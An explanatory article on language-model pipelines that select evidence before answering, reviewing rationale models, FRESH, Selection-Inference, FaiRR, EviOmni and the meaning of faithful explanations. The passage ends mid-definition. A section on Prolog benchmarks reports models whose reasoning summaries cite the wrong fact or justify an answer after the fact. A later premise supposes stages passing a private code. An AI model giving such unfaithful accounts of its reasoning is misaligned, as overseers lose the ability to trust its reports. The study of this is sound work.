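# Language-Model Pipelines That Select Evidence Before Answering

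## Models that answer only from selected text

Many question-answering systems work from a source text, such as a web page, a contract, or a set of search results. Some split the job between two components. A selector uses the question to pick out relevant statements from the text, and a second component produces the answer from those statements alone. This can improve accuracy because a short selection leaves out distracting material. It also seems to explain the answer without extra work, since the selected statements look like the grounds for it.

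Pipelines with this design now use large language models, but the design, its vocabulary and the main argument for it come from earlier research on small neural classifiers, done between about 2016 and 2020.

### Selector and predictor

An ordinary neural classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative takes in the whole review, and it is hard to tell which words determined the label. In a two-part system, a selector first marks some of the words or sentences, and a predictor then receives only those and outputs the label.

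*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) includes part of a film review that shows how much the answer depends on the selector. The reviewer praises the actors and a subplot for four sentences, then concludes that "the film ultimately fails" and complains about incoherence and stale action scenes. The correct label is negative. The predictor has the evidence it needs if the selector passes on the verdict. If the selector passes on only the praise, the predictor will most likely answer "positive", but a person can find the source of the error by reading the selection.

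The design goes back to Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They called the selector a generator, the predictor an encoder and the selection a rationale, and they asked that a rationale be short and sufficient: few words, but enough to yield nearly the same prediction as the full text. Nobody told their system which words to pick. They trained both parts together, on reviews and ratings alone, to minimise a cost with three terms:

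cost = (squared error of the predicted rating) + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of places where the selection starts or stops)

The error term pushes the selector towards informative words, while the other two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, push it towards a few unbroken phrases. The system was tested on beer reviews with separate ratings for look, smell and other qualities. In a review that gave five stars for look, it selected the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". To predict the look rating, it selected about 14 percent of the words in the test reviews, and 96 percent of those words were in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance.

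Training was the weak point. A text of *n* words has 2ⁿ possible selections, too many to try, so the training procedure samples a few and estimates from them. The estimates are noisy, and results vary widely with the random seed and the choice of λ₁ and λ₂.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether the selected phrase explains the label depends on what one wants from an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its output. The phrase "the film ultimately fails" is a very plausible explanation for the label "negative", but it would be unfaithful if the classifier had responded to something else, such as the review's length or the name of a director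 whose films got bad reviews in the training data.

Plausible explanations are easy to produce. A separate component trained on explanations that people wrote will give fluent, sensible reasons, but with no guarantee that they are connected to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but misrepresents how the model reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

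They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of wrong answers, but they would learn nothing about how the system decides. So neither human approval nor improved human performance can measure faithfulness. They treat a model's "inherent" interpretability as a claim that researchers must still test, and they prefer degrees of faithfulness to a yes-or-no judgment.

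### FRESH

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, kept the two-part design and got rid of the joint training. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), uses up to three separate models. For film reviews it goes like this:

1. Train a *support model* on whole reviews and their labels. Jain and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018 that is small by current standards. Its own predictions play no further part.
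2. Give every token (a word or piece of a word) a score for how much it seems to matter to the support model. One way is to read off attention weights, the numbers inside the network that govern how much each token feeds into the network's summary of the text. Another is to compute how sharply the output would change if the token's internal representation changed a little.
3. Turn the scores into a selection. The *extractor* keeps either the *k* highest-scoring tokens, wherever they stand, or the run of *k* consecutive tokens with the highest total. It can be a simple rule like this or a trained model. For film reviews *k* was 30 percent of the review, about the share that human annotators had marked.
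4. Train a new *classifier* on the selections and the labels, and test it on selections too. It never receives a full review.

The extractor here is the selector, and the classifier is the predictor.

The classifier lost surprisingly little on film reviews, scoring 0.94 in macro F1 (an accuracy measure that weighs both labels equally) against 0.95 for a model given the full text. The score dropped further, from 0.90 to 0.81, on single sentences of about 17 words, where a 20 percent selection leaves three or four. FRESH beat the joint training of Lei and colleagues on four of five datasets and roughly matched it on the fifth.

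The faithfulness claim seems at odds with step 2, because attention weights are a poor guide to what a model like BERT relied on. By the time the network assigns them, its representation of each word already mixes in information from the surrounding words. The scores may therefore misrepresent the support model. Jain and colleagues reply that this does not matter, since nobody uses the support model's label. Suppose the support model depended on the word "incoherence" but its attention weights pointed to "fails". The extractor passes on "fails", and the classifier labels the review from that word without ever receiving "incoherence". The selection is faithful *with respect to the classifier*, however bad the scores were and however complicated the classifier is. The method is "faithful by construction" because this guarantee follows from how the models are connected and doesn't have to be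 measured.

The guarantee is narrower than the phrase suggests, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. It identifies the part of the document that the classifier had to work with. It leaves open why the extractor chose that part, and how the classifier got from those words to a label. (Critics have since found other gaps.)

Jain and colleagues tested plausibility separately by having people do the classifier's task. Three annotators judged the sentiment of each of 100 film reviews from the selected words alone. They were right 92 percent of the time with unbroken FRESH selections, 84 percent with random unbroken stretches of the same length, and 99 percent with passages that human annotators had picked. Random stretches did well because film reviews are repetitive, so almost any third of one is enough to judge its sentiment. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions that require several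 sentences at once, people were right 69 percent of the time with FRESH selections, 65 percent with random stretches, and 87 percent with human-picked passages. The FRESH selections there were barely more useful to human readers than random ones, though the faithfulness argument still applies to them.

### Choosing a sentence to support a claim

Film reviews come without a question, but the system of Glockner and colleagues is closer to question answering because it checks claims against a document. Given the claim "Joan Crawford has had four marriages" and an encyclopedia article about her, it should select the sentence "Crawford married four times" and output "supports".

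One approach runs BERT on the claim paired with each sentence of the article, and once on the claim alone. Each run produces a label and a confidence score. The program outputs the label from the most confident run and selects that run's sentence, if it has one, as the evidence. Training weights each run's error by its relative confidence, so the model learns to give high confidence when a sentence helps and low confidence when it does not. This means that no one has to mark the right sentences in advance.

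On FEVER, a large collection of claims with Wikipedia evidence, this method did as well as a standard BERT that read the whole article, and both got about 90 percent right. Human annotators had marked about 80 percent of the selected sentences as evidence. On film reviews, the method got only 61 percent right, while the standard BERT got 90. Reviewers argue both sides, as in the review above, so a sentence of praise can be positive on its own even if the whole review is negative.

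In this setup, the predictor receives the claim along with the selected sentence. Earlier researchers had found phrases in FEVER claims that go with one label or the other regardless of the evidence, so Glockner and colleagues gave their model the option of selecting no sentence. It rarely did so. On a test set designed to make those phrases useless, its score fell to about 65, the same as standard BERT's. Restricting the evidence to one sentence had not stopped the model from relying on the claim's wording.

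### What changes with large language models

Research on small rationale models continues. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025), for instance, argues that they take little compute, are good enough for simple tasks, and could clean training data for larger models. For questions about documents, though, large language models now usually select the evidence and answer from it.

A single general-purpose language model can select the evidence or answer from it, whereas FRESH needs a newly trained classifier for each task. Developers can set up a large language model for either role by *prompting*, which means writing instructions and perhaps a few worked examples into the input without changing the model's weights. They can also use *fine-tuning*, which changes the weights through further training on examples of the task. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) used one pre-trained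 model both to select facts and to draw conclusions from them, with five worked examples in the prompt. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) fine-tuned a model for each role. The source text often comes from a search, as in *retrieval-augmented generation*, where a search component fetches documents related to the question and places them in the model's input.

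The other difference is that the model has *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned in training and can recall without being given any text. The name refers to the model's parameters, or weights. A practical way to find this knowledge is to ask the model the question alone. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) defines parametric knowledge as the model's response to the question in isolation, whether or not the response is correct.

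Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared answering questions without a source text to taking a closed-book exam. Their model, T5, first learned to fill in missing words in web text, such as a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions this way, such as "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" On TriviaQA quiz questions, a version with 220 million parameters got 24 percent right, and one with 11 billion got 42 percent.

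Current models recall far more. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent models with every search tool switched off on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions written to require long web searches. With four attempts per question, the best model answered 44.5 percent.

Models still draw on what they learned in pre-training when they are given a text to answer from. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested small models whose entire pre-training text is public, so they could check whether it contained the answer to each question. They then gave the models a passage containing the answer. One of the largest models, with 2.2 billion parameters, got 78 percent right when the answer had also appeared in the pre-training text and 74 percent when it had not. The gap appeared in nearly every model they tried, though some of it could come from easier questions being better covered on the web. What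 a model learned in pre-training can also conflict with the text. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) points to studies in which models often ignore the text they were given.

BERT also had parametric knowledge, so large models differ from the small ones partly in degree. The task matters too. A classifier can't use what it learned elsewhere to determine whether an unfamiliar reviewer liked an unfamiliar film, but a large model may already know Joan Crawford's views on marriage, since they very likely appeared many times in its training text. Training can keep most such knowledge out of a model. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced most names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders. The resulting models could recall almost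 no facts unaided, but they were better at answering from a supplied passage than matching models trained on unaltered text. However, they had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained from scratch for the purpose, unlike general-purpose models.

### A running example

A passage of five numbered facts will serve to make all this concrete:

1. Marie Curie's birthplace was Warsaw.
2. Pierre Curie's birthplace was Paris.
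3. Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes.
4. Warsaw stands on the river Vistula.
5. Paris stands on the river Seine.

The question is: *On which river does Marie Curie's birthplace stand?*

A good selector passes facts 1 and 4 to the answering component. Together they give the answer, the Vistula. Both are needed because fact 1 does not mention a river and fact 4 does not mention Curie. Facts 2 and 5 combine in the same way to give the Seine, so a selector that confuses the two Curies will lead the answering component to a wrong answer that seems well supported.

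A large language model may well answer "the Vistula" from the question alone. It may also do so from fact 1 alone, or from fact 3, which is irrelevant. If fact 1 instead gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Paris, the passage supports "the Seine", but the model's training still favours "the Vistula".

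## How selection-inference and extract-then-answer pipelines work

Answering the Curie question takes one reasoning step, which combines two facts. Many questions take several steps, and in 2022 large language models handled those badly. Creswell and colleagues tested models from DeepMind's Gopher family on 50 reasoning tasks. The models did well when the answer followed directly from one or two statements, and much worse when the text also included irrelevant statements or the answer took several steps. The largest model, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6 percent above chance on the 38 multiple-choice tasks.

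The system they built in response, Selection-Inference, never asks a model for more than one step at a time.

### The Selection-Inference loop

The system treats the source text as a list of statements, the *context*, and adds to the list as it goes. C₀ is the original list and Cₜ is the list after *t* steps. Given a question *q*, each step goes like this:

1. The selector gets Cₜ and *q*. It picks a few statements that belong together, and these are the selection, sₜ.
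2. The inference model gets sₜ and writes one new statement that follows from it, iₜ.
3. The program adds the new statement to the context, so that Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {iₜ}, and the next step begins.

A frozen Gopher model with 7 billion parameters does both selection and inference, with a different prompt for each. The selection prompt contains worked examples, each with a context, a question and a good selection, followed by the current context and question. The model scores the statements in the context and the program takes the most likely ones, so the model cannot invent facts at this step. The inference prompt contains worked examples of selections and the conclusions they lead to, followed by the current selection. The program keeps the first sentence the model writes.

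The inference model therefore doesn't receive the question, the unselected statements or any record of earlier steps. Without the question, it can't skip ahead to the answer.

Suppose the system runs for two steps on the Curie passage, and the selector first picks facts 2 and 5, which are about the wrong Curie's birthplace. The inference model receives "Pierre Curie's birthplace was Paris. We know that Paris stands on the river Seine." It writes "Pierre Curie's birthplace stands on the river Seine", which the program adds to the context as statement 6. For the second step, the selector gets all six statements and the same question, and this time picks facts 1 and 4. The inference model writes "Marie Curie's birthplace stands on the river Vistula." This was the last step, so the system returns that inference as its answer.

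In an example from Creswell and colleagues, the system is asked the colour of Greg, a lion. It first infers from another animal that swans are often grey, which is a fair conclusion but doesn't help answer the question. This false start does no harm because the loop only adds to the context. The system then infers from Brian, a white lion, that lions are often white, and from this that Greg is white. It has to derive the general claim about lions first because the passage doesn't state one.

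The order of the steps matters, though. If the selector had picked the right facts first and Pierre's second, the system would have returned its last inference, about Pierre and the Seine. A reader could spot the mistake because the answer names the wrong Curie, but the loop doesn't check whether it has answered the question. The published algorithm has a place for a stopping rule, but Creswell and colleagues left that rule to future work and ran a fixed number of steps.

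### What the prompted system achieved

They tested it on ten tasks. Five came from bAbI, a set of short synthetic stories about who went where or which animal is which colour. The other five came from ProofWriter, a set of plain-English logic puzzles that take up to five steps. Each puzzle gives rules such as "If someone is red then they are nice" and a statement to judge true or false.

The 7-billion-parameter model got 58.75 percent right inside the loop, compared with 2.94 percent when it answered directly and 41.32 percent with *chain of thought*, where the prompt's examples lead the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer in a single output. The 280-billion-parameter model reached only 44.03 percent with chain of thought.

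The 2.94 percent is misleading because it counts an answer as right only if the model's first sentence matched the expected answer exactly. A model without training in the format will often fail that test even if it can work out the answer. When Creswell and colleagues had the same small model score the possible answers and took the likeliest, it got 57.31 percent. That is almost level with the loop, though choosing from a list is easier because guesses are often right. The fairest of these comparisons is probably the one with chain of thought, which had the same worked examples and scoring.

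Fine-tuning separate copies of the model for selection and inference raised accuracy on the ProofWriter puzzles from 57.93 to 78.95 percent. The inference model needed about 300 training steps, while the selection model needed 40,000. Selection is harder because choosing the first two statements of a five-step proof requires planning the other four steps, whereas inference only requires combining the two statements.

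### The fine-tuned successor

Creswell and Shanahan addressed both weak points, stopping and planning. Their system keeps the selection-inference loop and adds two more models, a *halter* that determines when to stop and a *value function* that scores partial chains of reasoning. All four models are fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla, another DeepMind model.

The halter runs after every inference. For multiple-choice questions it works in two calls:

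1. The first call contains the question and the newest inference, and asks whether the model knows the answer. If the output is "No", the loop runs another step.
2. If the output is "Yes", a second call contains the newest inference and the answer choices, without the question, and asks which choice matches the inference most closely.

One example asks what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. In the first step, the system infers that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for aeroplanes, which isn't enough to answer the question. In the second, it combines this with a statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and infers that more runways at an airport usually mean less congestion. The halter's second call then has to match that sentence to one of four options, and the obvious match is "increasing the number of runways at the airport". This call deliberately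 leaves out the question so that the model has to use the inference, since the options alone don't reveal what is being asked.

If the halter never outputs "Yes" within a set number of steps, the system returns "Unknown". When it did answer, it was almost always right on ProofWriter, and right 87.5 and 83.7 percent of the time on two sets of science questions.

Unlike the multiple-choice halter, the ProofWriter halter makes a single call, which contains both the newest inference and the question, and outputs "True", "False" or "Unknown". Creswell and Shanahan present their design as the only one, among those they compare, in which the answer does not depend directly on the question. That is true of the multiple-choice halter's second call but not of this one. They argue that the question doesn't help by itself here, because for every puzzle that asks for a proof of a statement, the dataset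 has another that asks for a proof of its opposite. A model that used only the question would be right half the time. This is a good argument about ProofWriter, but it wouldn't apply to the Curie question, where a large model may already know the answer.

The value function handles planning by estimating the probability that the latest reasoning step is correct, given the context, the question and the reasoning so far. A correct step must be logically valid and lie on the shortest known proof, so the remark about swans would count as incorrect. The system uses these estimates in a *beam search*, which explores several chains at once. For example, it might sample three possible first steps and keep the best two. It would then sample three continuations of each, keep the best two of the six resulting chains, and repeat until all the surviving chains have halted. The value function doesn't write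 any part of the answer, but its estimates determine which chains survive, and it has access to the whole source text when it makes them.

Creswell and Shanahan trained the four models separately, on datasets that come with reference proofs. Each step of a proof gave them one training example for the selector and one for the inference model. For the halter, they labeled the last step of each proof "Yes" and every earlier step "No". For the value function, they made bad steps by replacing one of the correct statements with a random one and having the inference model draw a conclusion from the result. They never trained the system on whether its final answers were correct, so the selector was trained only to pick the statements in the proof, whether or not they led the later models to the correct answer.

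### Accuracy and the value of the split

The system got 88.1 percent on ProofWriter with search and 78.3 percent without. Nearly all of the gain came from long proofs. Search raised accuracy on five-step puzzles from 38.4 to 63.4 percent, while accuracy on one-step puzzles was close to perfect either way.

The science questions came from EntailmentBank, a set of grade-school questions with worked proofs. The system answered 83.2 percent correctly when the context had only the statements needed for the answer, and 72.9 percent when it also included distracting statements. Given the reference proofs, the halter picked the right option 88.8 percent of the time, so the halter caused some of the errors.

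These scores were far above those of a model trained to write a proof and then an answer in one go, which got 65.4 percent on ProofWriter and 7.8 percent on the science questions with distractors. Creswell and Shanahan also tested a hybrid that kept the halter and the search but used one model to write the whole proof, instead of separate selection and inference models. It got 85.4 percent on ProofWriter, and 82.9 and 76.2 percent on the science questions, the last of which is better than the full system's score. So most of the accuracy seems to come from the halter and the search, and little from the split between selecting and inferring. The case for the split has to rest on the quality of the reasoning the system produces. The hybrid's proofs often included facts that were not in the context.

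### FaiRR

*FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022) divides the work more finely, using three small fine-tuned models on the same kind of logic puzzle. A rule selector gets the statement to prove along with all the facts and rules, and picks one rule. A fact selector gets the statement, that rule and all the facts, and picks the facts that the rule needs. A composer gets the chosen rule and facts, and writes the conclusion. These steps repeat until the rule selector outputs a stop signal instead of a rule.

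A simple program, not a model, produces the answer. It searches the derived conclusions for the statement and outputs "true" if the statement is there, "not true" if its negation is there, and "unknown" otherwise. The program has no knowledge of the world that could influence the answer. However, the method only works when the system has the exact statement to look for, so it can't answer an open question like the one about the river.

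On puzzles of up to three steps, FaiRR answered 99.2 percent correctly, against 99.8 percent for an earlier model, also named ProofWriter, that reads the whole puzzle at every step. The 88.1 percent above isn't directly comparable, because that set includes five-step puzzles and leaves out those that need no steps. When Sanyal and colleagues replaced the people's names with names absent from both systems' training data, FaiRR fell to 96.8 percent and ProofWriter to 89.6 percent. When they used unfamiliar adjectives instead, ProofWriter was slightly more accurate.

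Given only the rule that blue people are quiet and the fact that Chris is blue, the older model correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. Given the additional fact that Steve is blue, it concluded that *Dave* is quiet and cited the fact about Chris as its proof, though Dave was not in the puzzle. FaiRR's composer would receive the sentence about Steve only if the fact selector picked it.

FaiRR's mistakes are also easier to trace to one component. In a sample of 50 errors, 80 percent came from the rule selector stopping too soon, and the rest from the composer drawing a wrong conclusion.

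### Current models on logic puzzles

Language models can now solve the kind of puzzles that these systems were built for. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tested eight recent reasoning models on 2,400 problems in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules. In each problem, the model has to decide whether a statement is provable. All eight were near perfect on the problems with the fewest steps. ProofWriter's puzzles need at most five steps, and four open-weight models, one of them very small, still averaged about 98 percent on the four-step Prolog problems.

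The same four models did worse on longer chains, averaging 70 percent at ten steps, where guessing gets 50. Beyond that, most of the eight models were close to guessing. The best, GPT-5.5, did well up to 16 steps but fell to 67 percent at 20. Length is part of the difficulty. Every fact and rule in these problems is necessary, so the deepest ones run to about 62,000 tokens. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues held the length constant and varied only the number of steps, they found that length and the number of steps each made the problems harder, to a similar degree.

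*QMFOL* (2026) reports better results. On its logic problems, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort and of Gemini 3.1 Pro held steady up to a depth of 20. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 scored only 60.31 percent overall. Results may differ between the benchmarks because of the length of the Prolog problems, or because solving them requires care with the order of names in a relation. Newer models have since come out, so the point at which accuracy drops has probably moved again.

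A loop like Selection-Inference could help with very long problems, because its inference model gets only a few lines regardless of the source text's length. But the selector still has to find those lines among tens of thousands of tokens. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested only models working alone.

The stronger argument for the design is that a current model's account of its reasoning can be wrong even when its answer is right. Al-Negheimish and colleagues made their unprovable problems by altering one fact, so they knew why each proof failed. At 22 steps, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 of these problems unprovable. Its reasoning summary named the altered fact in only 34 of those cases, and in 21 it named a different fact that was provable. OpenAI does not release the full reasoning, so they could check only the summary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full reasoning is available, named the altered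 fact in 11 percent of the problems it correctly called unprovable. It also called 97 of the 100 provable problems unprovable, so it seems to have stopped working through long problems and then picked a fact to justify that answer. A pipeline that derives its answer one recorded step at a time is meant to prevent this mismatch.

### Extracting evidence from search results

Selectors are more commonly used today in retrieval-augmented generation than on logic puzzles, which come with a list of statements. There, the source text may be five retrieved passages, much of it irrelevant, and processing it all takes time and money. Many systems therefore put an extractor between the search step and the answering step.

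Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write the basic scheme as two equations:

e = M_E(q, P)

o = M_G(q, e)

The selector is an extractor, M_E, that takes the question *q* and the set of retrieved passages *P* and produces a short piece of evidence, *e*. The answering stage is a generator, M_G, that takes *q* and *e* and produces the output, *o*.

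An extract-then-answer pipeline resembles one step of the Selection-Inference loop, with two large differences. First, the generator sees the question, so it can answer from what it learned in training, with or without the evidence. Second, the evidence can be new text. Many extractors, including the one Zhao and colleagues built, write a short summary instead of quoting the passage. Given the Curie passage, such an extractor might write "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, on the Vistula." The extractor has then done all the reasoning, and the generator only has to copy the last word.

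### EviOmni

EviOmni, an extractor from Zhao and colleagues, first writes a rationale identifying what is relevant in each passage. It then writes the evidence with the rationale in its context. The generator gets the evidence but not the rationale.

They had first tested this idea on a small scale by fine-tuning two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 620 examples, one to reason before extracting evidence and the other to extract it directly. On HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on more than one article, the extracted evidence contained the correct answer 67.7 percent of the time with reasoning and 60.6 percent without.

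The full system learns by *reinforcement learning*: it produces several attempts at each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The score is a weighted sum of three rewards:

R = λ₁R_answer + λ₂R_length + λ₃R_format

The format reward is 1 if the rationale, the evidence and the answer are each inside the right markers, and 0 otherwise. The length reward is higher when the evidence is much shorter than the passages and the rationale is long relative to the evidence. For the answer reward, the model answers the question three times, once from the passages and the rationale, once from the evidence alone, and once from everything together. The program scores each answer by the words it shares with the correct one, and averages the three scores.

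To get an answer from the evidence alone, Zhao and colleagues blank out the passages and the rationale, then run the model again from the beginning on what is left. Blocking the model's attention to the passages after it has written its evidence would not be enough, because it has already read them.

The algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), judges each attempt against the others for the same question:

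Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

An attempt with a positive Aᵢ becomes more likely. This formula exaggerates tiny differences. Two attempts that score 0.49 and 0.51 come out as −1 and +1, as if one were a clear failure and the other a clear success. Zhao and colleagues fix this by setting a minimum value for the denominator.

EviOmni was trained only on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but tested on other datasets too. The table gives the share of the 1.5-billion-parameter version's answers that exactly matched the correct one.

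| Questions | All five passages | Evidence only | Evidence is shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41.97% | 41.14% | 38.1 times |
| TriviaQA | 57.02% | 56.84% | 38.8 times |
| HotpotQA | 19.20% | 20.46% | 33.0 times |

Accuracy barely changed even though the generator received about one thirty-fifth of the text. A 7-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with a slightly larger loss on Natural Questions (from 48.78 to 46.95 percent) and a larger gain on HotpotQA (from 25.82 to 28.02 percent).

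Creswell and Shanahan trained their selector on reference proofs and never on final answers, whereas EviOmni's rewards depend heavily on final answers and use no annotated evidence. EviOmni's approach saves a great deal of annotation, as it did for Lei and colleagues with their beer reviews. But it also means that training favours any text that leads the generator to the right answer, whether or not a person would call that text evidence.

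### Attribute First, then Generate

Both of the designs so far aim at short answers. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, wanted answers of several sentences, each with a citation precise enough to check quickly. Systems that cite their sources often point to a whole document, which leaves the reader to find the relevant line. Their method works in three stages:

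1. A model picks out short spans of text, word for word, that help to answer the question.
2. A model sorts the spans into groups, one group for each sentence of the answer.
3. A model writes the answer one sentence at a time, each from its own group of spans, which then serves as that sentence's citation.

In one example, the question is what colour the carpet was at the Oscars and why it wasn't red. The selected spans include "will be a 'champagne' color this year" from one article and "so the talent could better transition from daytime arrivals to the evening" from another. The model combines these into one sentence saying that the carpet was champagne to suit the change from day to night.

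Slobodkin and colleagues describe the third stage as p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁:ᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁), the probability of the next answer sentence, sᵢ₊₁, given the sentences so far, s₁:ᵢ, and the next group of spans, Cᵢ₊₁. Read literally, this means the writing model gets only those two inputs, but their prompts also include the question and the source passages, with markers around the selected spans. The prompt tells the model to cover "all and only" the marked spans, though the model can still read the unmarked text.

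The model seems to use the text around the marked spans. Reviewers found 109 sentences in the answers and summaries that their citations did not fully support. About 42 percent of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as a marked span or in an adjacent sentence. In a pipeline that passed on only the spans, the model would have had to get those details elsewhere or leave them out.

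There are good reasons to give the model more context than the selected span, since a span cut from the middle of a sentence can be hard to understand alone. Keeping the earlier sentences in the prompt also helps. When Slobodkin and colleagues removed them, about 30 percent of the sentences they examined fitted less well with the rest of the text.

The method made answers easier to check than a standard prompting method in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. For question answering, people took 35 seconds to check an answer instead of 59, and they judged 94.4 percent of sentences fully supported by their citations, against 87.6 percent for the standard method. They found the answers slightly less helpful, at 4.5 out of 5 against 4.7. For summaries of several news articles, checking was again much faster, but a smaller share of sentences was fully supported, at 79.9 percent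 against 89.3. These figures come from a variant that plans and writes in a single call, so the model had the marked passages for the whole answer in its context at once.

### What each answering stage receives

The selected evidence can limit the answer only if later stages receive no other source text, and the systems differ a good deal on this. They also differ on whether later stages receive the question, which could let a model answer from its own knowledge. The table covers every stage after the selector that helps produce the answer, except the value function.

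| System | Component | Gets the question? | What it gets to work from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference, Creswell and colleagues | Inference model, whose last output is the answer | No | The selection |
| Fine-tuned successor, Creswell and Shanahan | Inference model | No | The selection |
| | Halter for science questions, stopping call | Yes | The newest inference |
| | Halter for science questions, answering call | No | The newest inference and the answer choices |
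| | Halter for ProofWriter, single call | Yes | The newest inference |
| FaiRR, Sanyal and colleagues | Composer | No | The chosen rule and facts |
| | Text-matching program | Yes, as the statement to look for | The derived conclusions |
| EviOmni, Zhao and colleagues | Generator | Yes | The evidence, in the extractor's words |
| Attribute First, then Generate, Slobodkin and colleagues | Writing model | Yes | The source passages with the selected spans marked, and the sentences written so far |

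## The argument that the selection explains the answer

Most of the designs above keep the source text from the stage that answers, and their designers conclude that the selection therefore explains the answer. Creswell and colleagues call the trace that Selection-Inference produces *causal*, and write that the model "cannot ignore reasoning when producing the final answer". Jain and colleagues made a similar claim for FRESH. But knowing which text goes into which model does not by itself explain an answer, and the argument needs five premises to get from one to the other.

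### The premises

1. The selection comes from the source text and adds nothing to it.
2. The answering stage gets nothing from the source text except the selection.
3. The answering stage has no other way to the answer.
4. The selection informs the answering stage only through what its words say.

If all of these hold, *the selection is the whole basis of the answer*. That is the first conclusion. The second needs one more premise:

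5. Each stage does what its label says. The selector picks out relevant statements, the inference model draws conclusions from them, and the halter checks whether those conclusions settle the question.

With this added, *the selection and the recorded steps show how the system reached its answer*.

Suppose a pipeline selects facts 1 and 4 of the Curie passage and answers "the Vistula". Premise 1 fails if the selector made up one of its statements, as an extractor that writes summaries may. Premise 2 fails if the answering stage can also read fact 5, as the writing model in Attribute First can. Premise 3 fails if the answering stage learned Curie's birthplace in training, as a large model probably did. Premise 4 fails if training has given the two stages a private code in which, say, selecting two facts means the Vistula and selecting three means the Seine. Premise 5 fails if the selector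 computed the answer before it selected any facts.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

Researchers have used the word "faithful" for claims at several points in this argument. Jain and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it reflects the information the model actually used. Jacovi and Goldberg set a stricter standard, that it accurately represent the model's reasoning process. But in another paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they observe that the literature accepts a highlighted passage as faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input. An explanation can meet one of these standards without meeting another, so it helps to have two names.

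A pipeline has *information-flow faithfulness* if the answering stage gets nothing from the source text except the selection. It has *reasoning faithfulness* if the selection and any stated steps show how the system actually reached its answer.

Information-flow faithfulness has an exact form. Let C be the source text, Q the question, S the selection and A the answer. Then:

P(A | S, Q, C) = P(A | S, Q)

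The answer is *conditionally independent* of the source given the question and the selection, which means that the rest of the source doesn't help predict the answer once those two are known. If facts 2, 3 and 5 in the Curie passage were replaced with facts about cheese and the selector still passed on facts 1 and 4, the probability of "the Vistula" would have to stay exactly the same.

The proof is short. Whatever goes on inside the answering stage, it is some procedure g that turns its inputs into an answer:

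A = g(S, Q, U)

Here U stands for the random numbers the model uses when it samples its words. The computer draws them without regard to the source. Once S and Q are fixed, nothing on the right-hand side varies with C, so the equation follows. The proof uses only premise 2, and it works whether g is a lookup table or a language model with a trillion parameters that nobody understands. In this sense, Jain and colleagues could promise faithfulness "even if the classifier is arbitrarily complex".

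The equation is general, but it puts no limits on g. It would still hold if g ignored the selection and output "the Vistula" whenever the question mentioned Curie and a river. The equation also takes the selection as given, so it doesn't explain where the selection came from or why the selector chose it. It is therefore much weaker than the first conclusion, that the selection is the whole basis of the answer.

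The selection contains everything the answering stage could have taken from the source, but the stage may not have used all of it. If the selector passes on facts 1, 3 and 4, the equation doesn't show whether the Nobel Prizes in fact 3 affected the answer.

Some components, such as the inference model in Selection-Inference, meet a stricter condition. This model receives the selection S but not the question Q or the rest of the context C, so its output I satisfies P(I | S, Q, C) = P(I | S). If the selection names Marie Curie, however, the model can still fill in her birthplace from memory.

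The search in Creswell and Shanahan's system is a harder case because the value function reads the whole source text and determines which chains of reasoning the search keeps. If the inference model always wrote the same conclusion from the same selection, the value function would only be choosing among selections and could count as part of the selector. In their formal description, though, the inference model samples its conclusions, so it could write two different sentences from the same two facts, and the value function could keep one of them because of something elsewhere in the source. That influence reaches the answer without passing through the selection, so the equation fails. The influence is limited, since the value function can only choose among sentences that the inference model wrote from the selected facts alone.

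### Connected and valid traces

Creswell and Shanahan have their own account of what a faithful system should produce, which borrows from logic. They build it from four definitions:

- A *reasoning step* is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where the selection s is a set of statements and the inference i is a single statement.
- A *reasoning trace* is a pair ⟨C, T⟩, where the context C is a set of statements and T is a sequence of reasoning steps.
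- A trace is *connected* if every statement in every selection is either in C or is the inference from an earlier step.
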